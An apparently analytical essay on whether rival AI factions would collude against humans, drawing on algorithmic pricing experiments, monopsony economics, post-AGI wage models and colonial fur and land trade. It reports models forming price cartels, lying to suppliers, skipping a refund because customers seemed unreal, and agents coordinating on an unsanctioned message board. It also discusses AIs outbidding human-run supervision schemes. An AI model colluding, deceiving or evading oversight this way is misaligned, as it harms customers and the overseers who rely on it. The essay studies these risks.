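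Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude in those tests either, though all three models lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games it played against the other two.

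More capable models therefore don't necessarily collude more. But Opus 5.5 offers little reassurance about AI factions, because a faction indifferent to humans would have no scruples about overcharging them. The earlier models are a better guide to what such a faction could do. They could negotiate a cartel, monitor its members and threaten those who cheated, and they also betrayed each other when that was profitable.

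### What breaks collusion

One seller who refuses to collude can sometimes bring prices down for everyone. Deshpande and Jacobson restored competitive prices by making only the few largest firms play best responses, which left the other language models with little to gain from colluding.

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove a more general result for a market where the cheapest seller wins all the customers. The AI sellers start in an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly with the price at its maximum of 1. Then a person takes over from one of them and uses a "no-regret" strategy, which over time earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. If that seller's profit was no higher than the median, the average market price falls to at most

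(ln N + 1)/N,

where N is the number of sellers. With ten sellers the limit is 0.33. The reason is that in an equilibrium no seller can gain by switching strategy, so the person earns no more than the AI did, and in a crowded market that was very little. But a no-regret seller always captures a fair part of the profit available. If that part is small, the total must be small too, and so must the price.

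With three sellers the limit is 0.70, which would be little help to people facing a handful of AI factions. Having several defectors lowers the limit, and with five defectors the price cannot exceed about 0.09. All these limits assume that the AIs chose their strategies without knowing who would defect. AIs that can adapt to the particular defector may keep the price high however many sellers there are. The defector must also be able to supply the whole market, which humans could do only if they still had something comparable to sell.

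Idowu and colleagues give cases of several other methods governments use against collusion. Leniency programs offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. The truck manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel it belonged to and avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros. Regulators can also make it harder for cartel members to detect cheating by one another, which is why competition authorities often recommend sealed bids. The European Commission had container shipping companies stop publishing their planned price rises. In France, three mobile operators had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands to keep their customers.

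Penalties have had mixed results with AI sellers. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which collusion between Q-learning programs nearly vanished once the penalties for pricing above the market average were heavy enough. But in the DeepSeek experiment, fines imposed by another copy of the model lowered the average price only from $1.67 to $1.64. Altering the model's internal activations while it reasoned worked much better, bringing the price down to $1.49.

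Most of these methods need an authority that can fine the sellers, pardon them or alter them. Humans weaker than every faction could not count on having one. A new entrant, or a large buyer who rewards cheating, could break a cartel without one, but only if the factions could not shut them out.

### Whether simulated markets are good evidence

Skeptics can object that these markets are artificial. Real sellers face uncertain demand, different costs, regulators, damage to their reputation and often many competitors who come and go. Asking two agents to maximize profit 300 times in a row encourages them to discover the benefits of cooperation. The vending machine tests have a further weakness, because the models often recognized that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real.

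*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that real markets offer no clean measurement to use instead, because nobody knows the true demand for a product and so nobody can calculate the competitive profit exactly. It also argues that the simple markets understate the danger, because the simulated agents coordinated without the stable sets of competitors and predictable seasons that help sellers do so in real markets.

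The point about measurement is fair, but the rest of the reply is weaker. Two agents that meet every period for 300 periods, with no newcomers and no change in demand, already have a very stable market. Better support comes from outside the simulations. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan cite studies of real markets in which pricing algorithms were associated with higher prices, and two laboratory studies in which prices rose as AI agents replaced people. In another laboratory study, however, markets that mixed people and AIs had lower prices than markets with people alone, because the two had trouble coordinating. There is good evidence that AI sellers can collude when there are few of them and they meet often, but much less evidence about larger or less stable markets.

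### From prices to power

AI factions could also agree on how to divide territory, or on what to take from humans. There is little direct evidence about such agreements. The evaluation group METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, but these agents were not rivals because they came from the same developer.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* responds to people who hope to play AIs off against each other. They might, for example, have one AI supervise another and reward it for reporting misconduct. They expect the supervisor to accept because the AIs have no loyalty to each other. Ruthenis, who wrote the post, thinks the supervised AI would usually make the supervisor a better offer.

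His reason is that the strong negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak. At each meeting, those present can push the terms in their favor, and nobody speaks for those who are absent. After many meetings the terms favor the strong, even if none of them set out to harm anyone. In his story of the tribe and the two colonizing nations, the nation that the tribe approaches likes the offer and takes it home to consider. Meanwhile, it meets with its enemy and hints at the tribe's dislike of that enemy to win some minor point. The enemy becomes more suspicious, which makes a trap less likely to work, so the tribe's offer has already lost value by the time the enemy outbids it.

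The enemy can usually offer the first nation more than the tribe can, because the two nations have so much else to trade. Suppose the tribe's help is worth 10 to the first nation. The enemy might give way on a border dispute or a trade treaty worth 15, which the tribe can't match. Similarly, humans might offer an AI a small reward for exposing a rival while the two AIs are bargaining over a much larger share of the world's resources.

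This argument better explains who would be left out of an agreement than why the AI systems would make one. A commenter on the post objected that colonizing powers mostly fought each other and that tribes took sides, with very different results for different tribes. Ruthenis asked how often the colonized ended up better off for it. The commenter had claimed only that the choice of ally seemed to have mattered a good deal, not that the colonized generally ended up better off.

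The same commenter thought Ruthenis had answered the wrong argument. In the commenter's view, some AIs would probably be partly aligned, meaning that they shared some human values. Concern for humanity would be the obvious cause for them to unite around, much as democracy was for the Allies in the Second World War. AIs without that concern might then form an opposing bloc out of necessity, as the Axis powers did, and would probably fall out if they won. Ruthenis conceded that this argument was stronger than the one he had answered. But it depends on some AIs being partly aligned, and none are in the scenario considered here.

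Another commenter doubted that AIs would get the chance to bargain. Engineers could run an AI as a service that handles one request, such as a treatment plan for the next five minutes, and then forgets it. Such an AI could not keep track of promises or punish cheats, which is what a cartel most needs its members to do. This is a sensible precaution while humans decide how AI systems run, but a faction that pursues its own goals over years would presumably keep records.

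### Obstacles to agreement among capable AIs

Ruthenis expects very capable AIs to have ways of reaching agreement that humans lack. They might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices and cooperate without communicating. They might also build a new AI whose goals were a weighted mix of their own and hand all their resources to it. Humans could not join in, because they could not check whether the new AI had the promised goals.

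Guive Assadi disagrees in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. In bargaining theory, even fully rational parties can fail to agree because they have private information or cannot commit to future conduct, and greater intelligence does not remove either problem.

Private information can prevent rivals from reaching a deal. Suppose two factions, A and B, dispute resources worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. If both know that A would win 60% of the time, A expects 50 from a fight and B expects 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Now suppose A has a secret weapon and puts its chances of winning at 80%, while B puts A's chances at 40%. A will not accept less than 70 and B will not accept less than 50, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. A could prove its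 strength by revealing the weapon, but then B could prepare a defense against it.

A bargain can also fail because one side cannot commit to keeping it. Suppose A and B agree to split the gains 60 to 40, and A can use its share to grow until it would win a fight 90% of the time. B would then expect nothing from a fight after costs, so A could demand almost everything. B can foresee this and may prefer to fight today, while it can still expect 30. Faster communication does not help, because B needs a reason to believe that A will keep its promise after the balance has changed.

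Some people expect AIs to solve the problem by showing each other their source code. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so a faction could hand over all the numbers that make up its system without revealing what it will do. He takes more seriously the idea of a treaty bot, an AI that the parties design together to enforce their agreement. But one party might hide a flaw in it during construction, and a less capable party might be unable to find the flaw. This applies to Ruthenis's jointly built successor as well. (He acknowledges that a faction might try to sabotage it, but expects AIs to manage, since humans sometimes succeed with international treaties.)

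Power may be harder to share than a market because the condition on δ applies only if a cheated partner survives to retaliate. If a faction could use a surprise attack to eliminate its rival and take the whole cartel profit, it would earn 1,600 in every later period instead of 800, and no amount of patience would make it keep the agreement. The threat of mutual destruction could restore the incentive to cooperate, but only while both sides could still carry it out.

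Agreements are therefore most likely to last when each faction can quickly detect a violation and survive it. A division of territory meets these conditions better than a secret price agreement, because a border is easier to watch than every discount a rival offers. Such a division could also harm humans even if the factions never discussed them, because the people in each territory would have only one faction to deal with.

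## Humans as suppliers of labor to rival AI systems

If AI factions divided up territory, the people in each territory would have only one employer, as well as only one seller to buy from. A single employer keeps pay low much as a cartel keeps prices high, so workers also have reason to want several factions competing to hire them. But a faction would compete for human labor only if the labor was worth more than it cost, and its AI systems could do much of the same work.

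### Why a single buyer pays less

Suppose each unit of labor is worth 50 to the factions. Some people would work for little more than 10 and others want more, so hiring L units takes a wage of 10 + L. If many factions compete, any faction that pays less than 50 loses its workers to one that pays slightly more. The wage rises to 50 and people supply 40 units. Workers' surplus, the amount they earn beyond the least they would have accepted, is ½ × 40 × 40 = 800.

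A single buyer has to consider how each new hire raises the wage it pays everyone else. If it already hires 20 units of labor at a wage of 30, hiring one more raises the wage to 31. The buyer would pay 31 for the new unit and 1 more for each of the other 20, a total of 51 for labor worth 50. It therefore stops at 20 units and pays 30. Workers' surplus falls to 200, and people who would have worked for 35 or 45 get no offer.

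Joan Robinson introduced the word monopsony in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). As Caldwell, Dube and Naidu recount in *Monopsony Makes it Big* (2026), she traced low pay to a supply of labor that is "imperfectly elastic". The elasticity of labor supply, η, is the percentage by which an employer's workforce grows when it raises its own wage by 1%. One more unit of labor costs the employer w(1 + 1/η), where w is the wage. It hires until that cost equals v, the value of the unit, so

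w = v × η/(1 + η).

In the example, raising the wage by 1% from 30 attracts 0.3 more units of labor, a 1.5% increase from 20. So η is 1.5, and the formula gives a wage of 50 × 1.5/2.5 = 30. If every worker would leave over the smallest pay cut, η would be infinite and the wage would equal v.

Adding one rival closes only part of the gap. Suppose two factions compete by choosing how much labor to hire, as Cournot's sellers choose how much to sell. Together they hire 26.7 units at a wage of 36.7, and workers' surplus is 356.

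These figures all assume one wage for everyone. A single buyer that knew the lowest wage each person would accept could pay each of them only that wage. It would then hire all 40 units and keep the full 800. Human employers rarely know so much about their workers, but an AI faction with access to people's bank records and messages might come close. A worker would then get more only with an offer from a rival.

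### Low pay with many employers

Economists long treated monopsony as a curiosity, since few towns have only one employer. Alan Manning opens *Monopsony in Motion* (2003) by asking what happens if an employer cuts pay by one cent. Under perfect competition every worker would leave immediately, but in reality most stay, because they don't know of a better job or like something about this one besides the pay. *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2020) credits the book with shifting research toward markets where many employers each have some power over wages.

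According to Caldwell and colleagues, most estimates of η lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. By the formula, an employer would pay workers half of what their labor is worth at an η of 1, two thirds at 2, and four fifths at 4. Actual pay can be higher, because minimum wages and ideas about fairness may keep employers from using all their power. In a study that Caldwell and colleagues cite, wages fell and profits rose at companies that hired managers with business degrees, but productivity did not change. They suspect that the companies could have paid less all along and that workplace norms had stopped the earlier managers from doing so.

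AI factions indifferent to humans would have no such norms, so having several factions to work for would not be enough to secure good pay. People would also need to hear about other factions' offers and be able to accept them, which would be hard for someone who relied on their current employer for training, housing or medical care.

### Employers who agreed not to compete

From at least 2005 to 2009, Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar had secret agreements not to recruit each other's employees. Matthew Gibson (2021), in *Policy Brief*, quotes emails in which Apple's Steve Jobs complained about a Google recruiter. Google's Eric Schmidt replied that the company would fire her within the hour, and Jobs answered with a smiley face.

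The companies didn't have to agree on salaries. Some recruiting departments kept lists of people they couldn't approach, and a company that noticed a violation called a senior manager at the other company. Trying to hire another company's engineer is much easier to notice than a secret discount, so this kind of cartel largely avoids the detection problem Stigler described.

A government investigation, prompted by a whistleblower, ended the agreements in 2009. Gibson used salaries employees reported on Glassdoor to compare the eight companies with others in the same industries, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco. Salaries at the eight were about 5% lower while the agreements lasted, and the difference had disappeared by 2012. Stock bonuses were about 40% lower, though the data were less complete. Gibson's 2024 version, *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, puts the salary loss at 5.6%.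 According to the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*, this came to around $28,000 per worker over five years and at least $3.1 billion in total. The companies settled the resulting lawsuits for $435 million.

The companies did not choose when to stop, so it is more likely that the end of the agreements caused the rise in pay. The 5% loss is much smaller than the fall from 50 to 30 in the example, but these workers were highly paid professionals who could still go to companies outside the agreements. Workers would have no such alternative under a pact among all the AI factions.

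The US South had many planters after the Civil War, and each could gain by hiring away another's workers. They complained about being outbid and got state legislatures to stop it. Nearly every former Confederate state made it a crime, called "enticement," to hire someone already under contract to another employer, and fined the new employer. In 1911, for instance, a Black worker named John Bridges quit his job near Wake Forest, North Carolina, in a dispute over wages. His former employer pursued him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court.

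Suresh Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, estimated the effects of these laws between 1875 and 1930 by comparing times and places with higher and lower fines. He first studied the work histories of 172 Black farmers in one Arkansas county. The laws mainly affected sharecroppers, who worked a landowner's fields for part of the crop, usually under a yearly contract. By his estimate, doubling the average fine of $126 cut a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year from 17% to 12%.

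Naidu also compared farm wages across the Southern states. A 10% higher fine went with wages less than 0.2% lower. The effect is tiny, but the wage figures cover day laborers, most of whom had no contract for a rival to break. In the 1940 census, he found that Black farm workers' earnings rose less with age if they had spent their working lives under higher fines, which fits the idea that people usually raise their earnings by moving to better jobs.

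The evidence on workers' moves comes from one county where the fine changed only twice, and legislatures may have raised fines when conditions were worsening for workers for other reasons. Naidu accounted for several of these, including falling cotton prices and poll taxes, and the effect on wages remained. The planters' example suggests that even many employers can limit competition if a court punishes those who compete for workers. AI factions would not need human courts for this if they could set up their own enforcer.

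### Adding an AI substitute

Suppose that an AI system can do the same work as a person for 25 a unit, in any quantity. No faction will then pay a person more than 25 a unit, however much the work is worth to it.

| Cost of the AI substitute | Buyers | Wage | Labor hired | Workers' surplus |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No substitute | Competing | 50 | 40 | 800 |
| No substitute | Single | 30 | 20 | 200 |
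| 25 | Competing | 25 | 15 | 112.5 |
| 25 | Single | 17.5 | 7.5 | 28 |
| Below 10 | Either | – | 0 | 0 |

Competition still leaves workers with four times the surplus that a single buyer would. But if the substitute costs less than 30, workers do worse with competing buyers and a substitute than with a single buyer and no substitute. The absolute gain from competition shrinks from 600 to about 84. If the substitute costs less than 10, neither kind of buyer hires anyone.

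A cheap substitute also weakens the usual remedies for monopsony. Without one, a minimum wage of 40 would make the single buyer hire 30 units of labor instead of 20, because hiring fewer people would no longer lower the wage. If a substitute were available at a cost of 25, the buyer would use it instead, and the same minimum wage would put everyone out of work.

Rivalry could make the substitute cheaper, since competing factions have more reason to build data centers. Suppose that competition brings its cost down to 25, while a pact to build fewer data centers would keep it at 40. If the factions in the pact also hired as a single employer, they would pay a wage of 25 for 15 units of labor, the same as workers get under competition. Any pact that kept the cost above 40 would be better for workers than the rivalry. The factions might not agree to such a pact, though, because they would be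 giving up cheap labor of their own.

### Comparative advantage

People who expect humans to keep their jobs often rely on comparative advantage, the idea that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or make 20 repairs, and a person can write one report or make one repair. The AI gives up five reports for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. The person should therefore make repairs and trade them for reports. If one repair trades for three reports, the person gets three reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI gets a repair for three reports instead of five.

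Both sides gain at any price between one report and five. Competition between factions would push the price toward five, while a single buyer could push it toward one. No faction would pay more than five, because above that price it could make the repair more cheaply itself. So a person who works eight hours can earn at most 40 reports a day. If food and housing cost the equivalent of 50 reports a day, the person gains from every trade but still cannot live on the pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* also distinguishes which tasks people should do from what they get paid for them.

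The gain disappears if the AI is better at both tasks by the same factor. If it could make 100 repairs an hour, each repair would take it as long as one report, as it does for the person, and neither would have any reason to trade. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* says such an exact match is unlikely, so wages rise in the simplest models once machines can do everything people can. It compares humans to Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, but it also allows that wages could fall to zero.

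The number of AI workers can grow faster than the number of foreign workers. A commenter on *What about the horses* estimates that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a new human worker, and about 20 minutes to start a new AI one. If an AI is more valuable writing reports than doing repairs, its owner can start a second copy to do the repairs. The advantage of hiring a person then depends on how much the computing power for another copy costs.

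*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that comparative advantage protects good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting humans, such as a shortage of computing power or a legal restriction on data centers. In the labor example, a restriction that raised the substitute's cost from 25 to 40 would raise workers' surplus from 112.5 to 450 under competition. Humans would have to impose the restriction while they still could, unless the factions had their own reasons to accept one.

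*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that comparative advantage also assumes the stronger party can't take what it wants or force people to work. Even with voluntary exchange, the weaker side may gain nothing. In the model in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), humans and lesser AIs get no economic benefit from more powerful AI agents in any equilibrium.

### Wages after AGI

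Economists disagree about how low the ceiling on wages would be. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence, defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In the model, computing power grows without limit but is scarce at any given moment. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes computing power that could produce $40 of goods elsewhere, hiring the nurse for that hour saves $40, and competing employers bid the hourly wage up to $40.

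AI eventually takes part in all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. Some other work, perhaps in hospitality or live entertainment, may stay entirely with people, but only where it pays less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. In the scenario considered here, even this work would need human customers, because a faction that doesn't value people has little reason to pay for their company.

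Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce exactly what they did before AGI. In a competitive economy labor is already where it produces most, so the move could not raise total output. The workers must therefore already produce at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it, and under competition their wages match what they produce. This applies to workers as a group, and people with particular skills can still earn less than before.

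Labor's share of income nevertheless falls to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. All the human brains on Earth would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic, mainly because he thinks land and other natural resources will run short. He uses a standard formula for total output,

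Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Tᶜ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and T is land. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. AIs that can do any job count as labor, and the wage is the extra output from one more unit of it, which is aY/L.

If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in the labor supply from AIs lowers wages by 94% when nothing else changes. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and doubling the level of technology would make up for that. Barnett therefore thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years. But he expects technology to approach physical limits eventually, while the number of AIs keeps growing on a fixed amount of land. He puts the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

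In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting shortage of labor pushes wages back up. But if an AI can do a person's job on less energy than the person needs from food, wages can settle at a level that supports the AI but is too low for the person to live on.

Barnett's result depends on counting AIs as workers. If they were counted as capital, adding more of them would raise wages in the same formula, as more machinery has done since the Industrial Revolution. But people had to operate most of those machines, and an AI that can do every job doesn't need an operator.

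The more important disagreement with Restrepo concerns land. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, since AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also calculates that wages and rents together would still rise, and notes that people own the land as well as their labor.

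Barnett's hopes for human welfare depend just as much on ownership. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they will have income from investments and other sources. Factions that don't value humans would have little reason to support people without property.

Both forecasts assume competitive markets. If the factions acted as a single employer, pay would fall below the cost of replacing people, as it does in the labor example. In an interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that the prospect of continued trade would give AIs a reason not to attack humans. Cheap human labor would weaken that argument. The factions can copy workers in minutes, but they cannot copy land. The growth in AI that lowers wages would raise land prices, which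 could benefit landowners, provided the factions had to pay them.

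## What rival buyers paid Native Americans for furs and land

Landowners would gain more from AI factions' demand for land if the factions bid against each other. Native Americans sold furs and land to Europeans, who competed in some places and acted as a single buyer in others. Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from colonial history, but economists and legal scholars have studied the prices closely enough to test how much sellers gained from having rival buyers.

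### Furs at Hudson Bay

In 1670 the English Crown gave the Hudson's Bay Company a charter to trade for furs around Hudson Bay, in what is now northern Canada. Most of the furs were beaver, which European hatters turned into felt. Native Americans hunted the animals and carried the pelts to the Company's posts, where they traded them for guns, kettles, cloth, tobacco and other goods. The Company kept detailed accounts, and the economists Carlos and Lewis have used them to work out what the sellers received.

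The accounts use a unit called the made beaver, the price of one prime beaver skin. The Company had an official price list, but its local managers usually charged more for goods than the list price. *Agents of their Own Desires* (Carlos and Lewis, 2001) uses a price index to measure what the sellers received. In 1730 the Company's largest post, York Factory, took in furs with an official value of 47,656 made beaver and gave in return goods worth 31,834 and gifts worth 1,900. The sellers received 70.8% of the official value, so the index is 70.8. The index is useful for how it changed rather than for its level, because the official list was mainly for bookkeeping and a figure below 100 doesn't mean that the Company cheated the sellers.

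At Fort Albany, another of the posts, the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. In 1732 the French trader La Vérendrye began competing for furs in the region, and the index jumped to 81, so the same furs bought about 16% more goods. At York Factory the index had settled at about 70 by 1724 and jumped in 1738, the year La Vérendrye set up a post in the area that supplied it with furs. By the early 1750s the index there had reached 115. Native traders helped push prices up by playing the English and the French off against each other.

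European demand was rising too. A beaver skin sold in London for a little over 5 shillings in most years between 1713 and 1722, usually for 7 to 9 shillings over the next two decades, and for about 12 on average after 1746. Carlos and Lewis attribute the price increases at the posts to both French competition and European demand. The timing suggests that French competition mattered a good deal. From 1723 to 1731, London prices averaged about 40% more than in the previous decade, but the price index at Fort Albany hardly moved. The index jumped in 1732, when beaver was selling in London for less than in 1729 or 1730.

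The Company's post at Churchill, farther north, had no French rivals. Carlos and Lewis (1999), in *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade*, found that rising European prices had little effect on what Native sellers were paid there. The comparison is fairly good because all three posts belonged to the same company and supplied the same market, but three posts is a small sample, and conditions around Churchill may have differed in other ways. The comparison suggests that the Company shared the higher European prices with its suppliers mainly where they could sell to someone else.

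Native Americans had some power even when they had only one buyer. Hunting, gathering and other traditional work took up at least three quarters of their labor, so they did not depend on the Company for most of their living, and it could not force them to trade. Before the French arrived, the Company tried to attract them by improving its goods, which they often rejected as unsatisfactory. Once it had a rival, it raised the price it paid for furs.

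### What higher prices did to the beaver

Carlos and Lewis found that as fur prices rose, Native hunters brought in more furs, though from a limited number of animals, and spent a larger share of their income on luxuries such as tobacco and fine cloth. This contradicts some writers' argument that hunters wanted a fixed amount of European goods and would work less if furs sold for more.

To estimate how many beaver were left, Carlos and Lewis used a standard formula from ecology. If X is the number of beaver, the population's natural growth in a year is

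aX − bX²,

where a is the fastest rate at which it can grow, and b is a divided by the largest population the land can support. Growth is slow when few beaver are left to breed, and slow again when the land is nearly full. It is greatest at half the maximum population. Hunters who keep the population there can take the largest possible number every year without reducing it, which ecologists call the maximum sustained yield.

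Until the 1730s the beaver populations around Fort Albany and York Factory were roughly half of what the land could support. They then fell to about a quarter. According to the formula, a population that small can sustain only three quarters of the maximum harvest.

| Post | French competition | Prices paid to Native sellers | Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Albany | Yes | Rose from about 70 to 81 in 1732, then further | Overharvested |
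| York Factory | Yes, from the 1730s | Rose from about 70 to 115 by the early 1750s | Overharvested |
| Churchill | No | More stable | Not overharvested |

These beaver numbers are simulated because nobody counted beaver at the time, but the Company's purchases are consistent with them. Fort Albany bought nearly 23,000 skins a year in 1748 and 1749, fewer than 6,000 in 1756, and 3,600 in 1770. The French may have bought some of the missing furs, but that can hardly explain the 1770 figure, because French rule in Canada had ended seven years earlier.

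Hunters could have protected the beaver by taking fewer, but a family that spared some could not be sure of finding them the next year. By custom, outsiders could not take furs for trade from another group's territory, but they could kill game there for food, including beaver. This custom was sensible where a bad hunt could mean starvation, though it gave each family less reason to conserve. Carlos and Lewis call the lack of well-defined property rights "a crucial element" in the depletion.

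The number of buyers also mattered. A sole buyer benefits if hunters leave beaver alive, because it can buy the offspring later. A company with a rival has less reason to conserve beaver, since the rival may buy the offspring first. In their earlier study, *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, Carlos and Lewis (1993) found that beaver declined around all three posts but found no overharvesting at Churchill.

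The sellers lost much of their gain as beaver became scarcer. York Factory bought about 31,000 beaver a year for most of the 1730s and about 18,000 a year in the 1750s. Even at an index of 115, sellers would have received slightly fewer goods for 18,000 beaver than they did for 31,000 at 70. Native hunters were also selling to the French by then, so their total income may still have been higher. But competition between buyers can lead suppliers to deplete a resource they all depend on, unless the suppliers can limit how much each of them sells.

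### The North West Company and the merger of 1821

After 1763, Montreal merchants took over the French fur trade, and some of them formed the North West Company. According to a 1922–23 Canadian yearbook kept by Statistics Canada, such partnerships formed after traders had followed each other into each new fur district and undersold one another until some or all were ruined. The North West Company absorbed a breakaway rival, the XY Company, in 1804, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *History of the North West Company*.

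*Fur Trade Rivalries (1795-1821)* reports that competition between the two remaining companies, the North West Company and the Hudson's Bay Company, raised the prices Native sellers received for furs and lowered the prices they paid for trade goods. But some traders tried to bully trappers into dealing with only one company, and the companies used more alcohol in the trade.

The rivalry also became violent. In 1812 the Hudson's Bay Company and Lord Selkirk settled Scottish farmers at Red River, in present-day Manitoba, where First Nations and the Métis, a people of mixed Native and European descent, already lived. The North West Company depended on the Métis there for pemmican, the preserved meat that fed its northern posts. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *The North West Company, 1779–1821*, Métis hunters working for the company killed 21 settlers at the Battle of Seven Oaks in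 1816. Selkirk retaliated by capturing the company's post at Fort William.

By the late 1810s both companies were close to financial ruin. They merged in 1821 under the Hudson's Bay Company's name, and *The Merger of 1821* says the British government forced them to. The merged company was then the only fur buyer in most of the region for more than two decades, until trappers to the south began to offer serious competition.

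The historian Theodore Binnema, quoted in Daily Kos' *Indians 101*, writes that the company then closed posts, offered a smaller range of goods and "drove a harder bargain." *The Hudson's Bay Company's Monopoly (1821-1850)* adds that hunters may have paid more than necessary for the goods they wanted, but that violence and alcohol use declined. Unlike the earlier price index, these accounts give only the direction of the change, not its size. Even without the merger, the sellers might have had to accept worse terms. According to OpenTextBC's *The New HBC and the New Nation to 1860*, epidemics returned to the Prairies in 1818, together with famine and fighting over scarce resources.

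### One lawful buyer for land

In most places, the law ended competition for land early. Massachusetts restricted private purchases from Native Americans in 1634, and almost every other colony did the same once it began to acquire much Native land. The main exceptions, according to Kades (2001), in *History and Interpretation of the Great Case of Johnson v. M'Intosh*, were Rhode Island, where official approval was a formality, and Illinois while the French governed it. Britain extended the ban on private purchases to all its American colonies in the Royal Proclamation of 1763, and the United States kept the policy after independence.

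In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that Native nations could transfer title to their land only to the United States. *The Origins and Legacy of Justice Marshall's "New Rule" of Conquest* (Engle, 2004) summarizes the dispute. Thomas Johnson belonged to a company that bought land in what is now Illinois from the Piankashaw in 1775. William McIntosh bought some of the same land from the federal government in 1815. Johnson's heirs sued and lost, though Chief Justice John Marshall held that Native nations had a right to occupy their land.

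In *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), the legal scholar Eric Kades argues that the main effect of this rule was to keep land cheap. He imagines two buyers and two plots that settlers will buy for $3 each. If the buyers agree to bid low, each gets a plot for 2 cents and makes $2.98. If they compete, each pays $1 and makes $2. But if only one of them bids low, the other takes both plots at $1 each and makes $4. Each buyer therefore has a reason to break the agreement, as members of a cartel do. If either does, the sellers receive $2 in total instead of 4 cents.

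The law removed private buyers' incentive to outbid the government. They could still offer more, but American courts would not recognize the deed, so they would have nothing to resell. The government didn't have to patrol the frontier to enforce this. Kades found no record of private purchases from Native Americans after the decision.

The prices in his example are loosely historical. East of the Mississippi, the United States usually paid Native Americans less than 2 cents an acre and charged settlers about $2 or more. Expenses accounted for little of the difference. Up to the War of 1812, the government spent about $90,000 in Indiana on surveys, salaries and boards of commissioners, roughly what a single land office there earned in its first five months of sales.

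However, the competitive price of $1 is Kades's assumption. The $1.98 difference also doesn't show how much Native sellers lost because buyers didn't compete. Land was worth more to settlers once the government had surveyed it, guaranteed the title and brought in neighbors. Competing speculators would have paid for some of that expected increase, but probably not all of it.

### Bargaining under the threat of war

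A single buyer can't dictate the price when there is only one seller. A Native nation with an undisputed claim to an area could refuse to sell, and the buyer couldn't get that land from anyone else. Kades therefore also asks why the United States bought land at all, why it usually paid so little, and why it rarely fought for it.

He answers the first question by pointing to the damage and expense of war. Native forces destroyed or damaged more than half of Plymouth Colony's towns in King Philip's War, which killed one in twelve of the colony's men. During Pontiac's Uprising in 1763, Native forces killed or captured about 2,000 traders and settlers. George Washington told Congress in 1783 that buying the land would cost less than an "Indian War," and Secretary of War Henry Knox gave the same advice in 1790. The political writer Pelatiah Webster thought it "much cheaper to purchase their lands"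 than to take them by force. In all, the United States paid more than $800 million for Native land.

The legal scholar Felix Cohen saw these payments as a sign of good faith. He pointed out that the government kept paying even though, by the end of the 18th century, Americans east of the Mississippi outnumbered Native people by at least twenty to one. Kades replies that even a war the United States was sure to win would have been expensive. His evidence is mostly officials' own statements, but the officials had little reason to pretend they were paying merely to save money.

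A wide range of prices would have avoided war. Kades gives an example in which a peaceful sale is worth 10 to the two sides together. If both insist on tough terms, they fight, and the United States gets 2 and the Native nation gets nothing. If only the United States is tough, it gets 9 and the Native nation gets 1. If only the Native nation is tough, it gets 7 and the United States gets 3. Both sides prefer either bargain to war, so the result depends on which side can convince the other that it won't give way.

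The United States had several ways to move the result toward 9 and 1. In 1786 it hinted to the Shawnee that it would attack if they refused its terms, although Knox later admitted that it had no prospect of winning a war. It also made the sellers compete. In 1804 the Delaware and the Piankashaw both claimed land in southwestern Indiana, and neither wanted to sell. William Henry Harrison, the US negotiator, got the Delaware to agree first. The Piankashaw feared that they would lose both the land and the payments, and signed less than two weeks later.

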